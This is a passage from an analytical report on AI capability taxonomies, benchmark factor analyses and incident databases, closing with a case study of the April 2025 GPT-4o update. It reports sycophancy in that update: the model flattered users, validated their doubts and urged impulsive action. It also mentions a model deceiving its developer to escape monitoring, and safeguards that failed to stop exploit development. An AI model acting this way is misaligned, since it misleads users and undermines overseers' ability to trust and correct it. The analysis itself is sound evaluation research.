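| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor explains 75% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | One dimension explains 79.4% of total variance |

Shared variance leaves out whatever is peculiar to one test, so the 72% is not directly comparable with the other percentages.

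The number of factors also depends on the researchers' rules for keeping them. Maimon and colleagues kept enough factors to explain 85% of the variance. They also required the factors to be uncorrelated, so their analysis could not have shown that the eight skills overlap. Zhu kept a factor only if it explained more variance than a factor in random data of the same size would. With 96 models, a small but real second factor could easily fail this test.

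Zhu also used 11 of the benchmarks to predict each of the other four, which imitate paid work such as coding at a command line and serving customers with software tools. A single average score explained 77% of the variance in these four benchmarks, and three factors explained 81%, so the factors captured some information that the average missed. This small improvement reversed when Zhu used a different family of statistical methods, which fitted the data less well. The work benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

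Epoch AI, a research group, combines 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which places models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on the same scale, so a model scores higher if it does well on harder benchmarks. The method assumes that capability has one dimension, but Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the predicted scores match the real ones very well. "Claudiness" is the main pattern left over, a second dimension named after Anthropic's Claude models. If one company's models can account for this dimension, it may reflect how a developer trains its models more than any natural division between abilities.

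### The effects of size, date and scoring

Larger and newer models tend to be better at everything, which explains part of the general factor. In Kearns's data, model size accounts for about 47% of the variation in the dominant factor, and controlling for size lowers the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor.

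Epoch AI warns that a benchmark will correlate highly with others if its scores come from models released years apart, because those models differ on almost any task. It gives the example of METR's Time Horizons, which measures how long a task an AI agent can complete and correlates highly with other benchmarks even though current models differ on it. The general index is therefore likely to be less informative for comparing two models from the same month than the correlations suggest.

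The way researchers scale the scores also affects the factors they find. When Kearns allowed for model size and rescaled the scores, the dominant factor split into two, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance. Rescaling the scores without allowing for size produced almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the rescaling probably caused most of the split, although Kearns presents it as a benefit of separating size from ability. A similar rescaling had the opposite effect on Zhu's data, raising the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%.

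### Agreement within and between categories

Scores on tests in the same category correlate a little more strongly than scores on tests in different categories. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them.

The factor analyses by Burnell and colleagues, Kearns and Zhu include no test dedicated to hacking, biological weapons or persuasion. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has published hacking scores alongside other scores for seven models, which is enough for a rough check. The table shows the correlations between these scores.

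| | CVE-Bench (hacking) | Cybench (hacking) |
|---|---|---|
| The other hacking test | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Scores on the hacking tests correlate with software engineering scores about as strongly as they do with each other, and less strongly with science scores. This suggests a category for software work more than one for cybersecurity alone, though with seven models the differences could be due to chance. General knowledge would have been a poor guide to hacking ability, since the seven models scored between 85.5% and 90.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, but between 16.7% and 73.5% on Cybench.

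A test's label can also be misleading. Burnell and colleagues found that BBQ and TruthfulQA, which evaluators would normally class as tests of bias and misinformation, both loaded on the reasoning factor, along with school mathematics. Maimon and colleagues found that two sets of factual questions, GPQA and TriviaQA, belonged to different factors, while a mathematics test and a summarising test belonged to the same one. They think the mathematics and summarising tests both reward exactness.

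### Safety benchmarks that track capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability. Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both capability and training compute, so a company could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. The paper recommends that safety researchers set goals they can measure separately from general capability.

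A test that tracks capability may still matter to users, because a model that repeats fewer false beliefs is safer to rely on, whatever caused the improvement. But a company that reported a higher capability index and a higher TruthfulQA score as separate achievements might be counting one improvement twice.

Later evidence suggests that some safety-related qualities are more separate from capability. Maimon and colleagues found a factor for social and ethical judgement, although their method forces its factors to be uncorrelated. Refusals can also vary independently of capability. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. A developer can change how often a model refuses without greatly changing its capabilities, so it may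 be worth testing propensities separately even if scores on most capability tests are correlated.

### Repeated measurements or separable abilities

If one dimension explains most of the variation, separate capability categories may largely repeat the same measurement. A company could then learn much of what it needed from a general index, and a jump in the index would be a warning about both hacking and biology. In Zhu's results, however, the average score predicted the work benchmarks with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. On a test with a standard deviation of 20 points, that is more than 9 points, which is tolerable for ranking models but not for deciding whether one has crossed a capability threshold.

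On the other reading, the correlations only reflect how developers have trained models so far. If every new model gets more training in both code and biology, the two scores will rise together even if neither ability depends on the other. To find out which reading is right, researchers would have to change the training for one ability and measure the effect on the others.

Moonshot made part of this comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, then removed both while keeping the general coding tasks. On an internal test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws, the released model solved 81.0% of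 the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with both left in.

Leaving out the security material doubled the share of unsolved tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, which is some evidence that training can separate hacking from other abilities. But most of the hacking ability evidently survived. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3% of the tasks, so the released model improved by 47.7 percentage points without the material. Including it would have added only another 9.5. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also found the released model about level with an Anthropic model from June 2026 on three new simulated networks.

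This could mean that hacking depends heavily on general coding skill, or that the cuts came too late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which may already have learned a lot about security. To show that the two abilities are separate, Moonshot would also need to show that both versions code equally well, but neither Maier nor Constantin gives a coding score for the unreleased version.

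Even closely related abilities can appear to improve at very different rates. The score on Moonshot's internal test of long coding projects rose from 55.95% to 61.2% between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, while the score on the exploit test more than doubled. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gains are not directly comparable, but anyone who followed only the coding score would have had little warning of the rise in the exploit score.

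*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that another Chinese developer, Z.ai, did the reverse and deliberately rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws, and that this skill improved as training continued. The model also became better at building exploits, so developers may find it hard to separate the two skills in training.

### How the choice of tests limits the factors

A factor can appear only if the analysis includes tests that depend on it. Burnell and colleagues could find a language-modelling factor because their data included four tests of that ability. Zhu excluded the only benchmark with images from the main analysis because too few models had scores for it, so that analysis could not have found a visual factor, however well or badly the models handled images.

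Factor analysis also misses a capability that only one test measures, because it treats anything that shows up in only one test as noise. Maimon and colleagues consider this an advantage, since one odd benchmark can't distort the results. But if only one of 44 tests covered biological weapons, the method would discard whatever made that test different from the other 43. The gaps that auditors find in benchmarks therefore carry over into factor analysis, and a researcher who used the resulting factors to draw up a new taxonomy could easily leave out the same dangers as the old one.

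*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* avoids some of these problems by rating each question's demands. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the same scales, had GPT-4o rate each question from 0 to 5 on dimensions such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of natural science. These ratings stay the same when new models are added to the comparison, whereas factors can change. But none of the dimensions *Scales++* lists is a dangerous capability, so an evaluator measuring hacking ability would still have to decide which combination of demands hacking involves.

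## Incident records as a check on the categories

Many AI taxonomies are written before most of the harms they list have happened. Once AI systems are in use, researchers can compare the categories with real incidents. If many incidents fit no category, or are concentrated in one that has few tests, the taxonomy probably needs revising. How far to trust the comparison depends on who collected the incidents and how they sorted them.

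### How cases enter the record

The AI Incident Database, which opened in November 2020, is a public collection of events in which AI allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Members of the public submit reports, most of them news articles, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or one already in the database. By 2024 the database held more than 750 incidents (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify these incidents and now covers 1,600 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *How is AI harming us?*).

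The editors' definition of harm is itself a classification, and some reports don't fit it. The editors received at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli forces were using at Palestinian checkpoints, but did not accept them as incidents because none described the system misidentifying anyone. Someone who regards the surveillance itself as a violation of privacy would have counted it as harm from the start. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed a second class, "issues", for harms that have yet to occur or that nobody has detected, and "variants" for repeats of a known failure in the same system.

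### How coders sort the cases

The database hosts several taxonomies, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same event differently. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy covers technical causes. A coder records what the system was for (such as translation), how it worked (such as a transformer network) and what went wrong (such as biased data). Coders can add new tags, so they aren't limited to a fixed list. But news reports seldom explain technical faults, so coders often have to infer them and mark each label as "known" or "potential". Pittaras and McGregor (2022) report in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* that 51% of the labels for the first 41 incidents were only potential.

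CSET's scheme sorts incidents by harm. Tangible harm is observable injury, loss or damage, while intangible harm, such as an invasion of privacy, usually can't be observed directly. By 2024 coders had applied CSET's scheme to 214 incidents and the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme to 188, each roughly a quarter of the database.

The table shows how often coders could not give a definite answer. The first four rows come from an earlier CSET scheme, described on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, under which two people independently classified each of 100 incidents. The last row comes from the database's MIT causal taxonomy labels, which a language model assigned.

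| Question | Incidents | "Unclear", "unknown" or "other" |
|---|---|---|
| Did harm occur, or was it a near miss? | 100 | 44% |
| Was it deliberate or an accident? | 100 | 24% |
| What kind of failure caused it? | 100 | 22% |
| How severe was the harm? | 100 | 16% |
| Was it intentional? (language model) | 988 | 1.2% |

In the ICD's terms, the human coders' answers are mostly "unspecified", so better reports would help more than new categories. The language model's 1.2% may be a worse result than theirs, even though it looks better, because the model was working from the same kind of news reports and may have guessed where a person would have admitted not knowing, much as coders once assumed that syphilis had caused an aneurysm. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the incidents and the questions differ.

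### How far coders agree

Paeth and colleagues write that better definitions and examples reduced the differences between CSET's annotators but did not remove them, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experience. They don't give a figure for this, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) gives one for two experts who separately classified ten incidents. It uses a weighted version of Cohen's kappa for ordered scales, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a rating of 2 against a 3 counts as one point and a 1 against a 4 counts as nine.

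The experts' agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU AI Act. These scores are low for people who had the same instructions and reports, although ten incidents give only a rough estimate.

The researchers then compared eight language models' labels with those the experts had agreed on after discussion. On the EU risk levels, four models did worse than chance. After the researchers clarified the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the agreement between the experts on all five of the tracker's taxonomies. However, Opus 4.6 had proposed the clarifications at the researchers' request after reading the models' reasoning about the same ten incidents, so the result doesn't show how well it would classify new ones. Matching the experts also means less where they barely agreed with each other.

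### Events that the categories did not fit

While building the tracker's classification tool, Simon Mylius found that the MIT repository's risk domains had no specific category for physical harm, financial loss or damage to property. The domains describe types of risk, but policymakers would probably want to know who was hurt and how much was lost. Mylius therefore had the tool also rate the severity of ten kinds of harm, based on CSET's scheme (*Scalable AI Incident Classification*, 2025).

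None of those ten categories was psychological harm. The earlier CSET scheme had included it, and coders found it in 18 of the 100 incidents, more often than they found physical harm. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* also lists it as one of nine main types. An analyst using the ten-category scale would have had no obvious place to record a case in which a chatbot encouraged a user's delusions. The tracker's scale has since grown to 13 categories.

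Goals, Methods and Failures has a different gap. In a typical deepfake fraud, the software works as its developers intended, so there is no technical failure to record. Paeth and colleagues suggest leaving such cases out of the scheme, but these cases are no longer a small exception. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents, and that the share of incidents that were intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), an analysis of 499 incidents, avoids the problem by including failures in how people use a system as well as in how developers build it.

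The EU AI Act's list of high-risk applications also covers less than half of the recorded incidents. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* put 3% of incidents in the Act's prohibited class and 35% in its high-risk class. The other 62% would fall in the two classes with light obligations or none. These figures are rough because language models did the classifying and were least accurate with this taxonomy. They also don't prove that the law neglects the remaining harms, since fraud, for example, is illegal whether or not it involves AI.

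### Risks that developers mention and harms that occur

A model card is a document in which developers describe an AI model and its limitations. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected all 461,181 cards that were on Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116 (14%) had a section about risks, and in 52,983 of those the developers had left the template's request for details unanswered. Most of the rest were duplicates, and removing them left 2,672 cards with text of their own.

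They used GPT-4o to extract each risk and assign it to one of the MIT repository's seven domains. When they checked 50 of its classifications by hand, 84% matched their own. They then sorted 869 cases from the AI Incident Database in the same way and compared both sets with 967 risks from researchers' taxonomies.

| Domain | Developers' model cards | Researchers' taxonomies | Recorded incidents |
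|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | – | 27% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | – | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The two domains without a figure for researchers make up the remaining 40% of researchers' risks. Developers wrote mostly about what they could observe while building a model, such as biased output or errors on long texts. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents, but malicious use as a whole made up only 4% of developers' risks.

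Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers have a blind spot for malicious use too. This conclusion is less convincing, because 17% is not far below 22%, and the shares measure different things. A taxonomy lists fraud once or twice however often it happens, while a database gains an entry for each new case that reaches the news, so the shares would differ even if researchers named every risk exactly once. The comparison is a reason to ask whether there are enough tests for fraud, but it can't show that researchers overlooked it.

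The researchers also classified the developers' risks with an older DeepMind taxonomy that has no category for system failures. More than 62% of the risks fell under representation and toxicity, compared with 44% under the closest MIT domain. The risks were the same, as in the double coding of death certificates, so the difference comes from the categories. A reader who saw only the larger figure might conclude that developers wrote about little except offensive or biased output.

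### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Overreliance ranked near the bottom of both the incident record and developers' concerns when OpenAI ran into a related problem. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

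OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One change rewarded the model in training for the kind of answer that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

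The account describes these checks:

| Subject | Check at the time | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Automated tests | Results generally good |
| Harm by malicious users; answers about suicide and health | Safety tests | Could block a release |
| Hallucination and deception | Some tests | Mainly tracked progress |
| How the model feels to use | Hands-on sessions with experienced staff | Some thought it slightly off |
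| Whether users like the model | Trial with a small number of users | Favoured release |
| Sycophancy | No specific test before release | None |
| Emotional reliance | Research only | None |

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems, including problems with personality, block a launch even when it could not measure them precisely. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Protections such as break reminders and parental controls are meant to limit harm during use.

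On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI. They argue that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that its protections for young people lead the industry. The allegations concern ChatGPT over a longer period, so they are not evidence of what one update did in a few days.

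AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the states brought the cases under consumer protection law. This law adds another way to classify harms, by whether the company treated its customers fairly and told them the truth about its product. One lawsuit can therefore combine behaviours that an AI taxonomy would divide between overreliance, misinformation and misuse. An evaluator who followed the states' account would test whether weeks of building a user's trust led to worse advice from the model. Separate tests of flattery and medical accuracy could both miss that effect.

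### A missing category, a missing test or a disregarded warning

A missing category is the weakest explanation for the GPT-4o sycophancy episode. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework the same month, but that category covered a model's ability to change people's minds. Tests of that ability would probably not have caught a model that agreed with its users too much.

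The missing test explains more, because without it the main evidence about how people would respond to the update was whether they said they liked it, and a flattering model can be expected to do well on that question. OpenAI had also just used thumbs-up data in training. The trial was therefore likely to reward the same fault that the training had introduced, and would have been misleading even with many more users.

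Some of the expert testers were concerned about the model's tone and style, but none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of their concerns, but decided to trust the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. A sycophancy score would have given the testers firmer evidence for their concerns.

Even a sycophancy score might not have stopped the release, though, because OpenAI already had tests for hallucination and deception and mostly used them to track progress rather than to block launches. The release probably went ahead because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and its rules gave behavioural problems little weight in launch decisions. Classification did matter in that sense, since OpenAI treated sycophancy as a matter of personality rather than safety. All of this rests on the company's own account, which is unusually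 frank, but an outside investigator might have given more weight to the warning.

### What counts as one incident

Definitions of an incident differ, which affects every figure above. The survey *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, July 2026) points out that the OECD and the EU AI Act require harm to have occurred, while the AI Incident Database accepts near misses. California's SB 53 covers some events that hurt nobody, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. The Hugging Face incident would probably qualify for the database, but whether it involved the "serious harm" to property in the EU definition is less clear.

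The survey also leaves open when an incident begins and ends, and how to count one failure that affects many people. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time of the update. If one in 100,000 of them made a harmful decision because of the update, that would be 5,000 cases. An editor could record them as a single incident, with the same weight in the totals as one accident with a warehouse robot. Adding all 5,000 separately to Rao and colleagues' 869 incidents would raise overreliance from 2% of the total to about 85%.

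Sidhu and colleagues also ask how categories can stay meaningful as the technology changes. A taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the taxonomy would fix this but make years harder to compare, as revisions did for causes of death.

### Harms that leave no record

News outlets favour sudden events with identifiable victims. Paeth and colleagues give the example of YouTube recommendations that allegedly showed more content about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Any harm was spread across many viewers, and it is unclear whether any one of them was a victim. Slow harms to jobs or the environment are also hard to trace to a particular system, so the 4% share for socioeconomic and environmental harm is probably too low.

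Better monitoring by companies would help, but their systems also miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Outsiders also depend on what a company chooses to publish. Without OpenAI's account, someone coding the GPT-4o update as an incident could at best have labelled the role of user feedback as "potential".

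Incident records are least useful for judging the risk of rare catastrophes. If a disaster had a 5% chance of happening each year, the chance of six years without one would be 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If a database listed no AI-assisted biological attacks, that would therefore be weak evidence that the danger is small. Aviation and other high-risk industries partly make up for this by collecting reports of near misses, which are far more common than disasters. AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.
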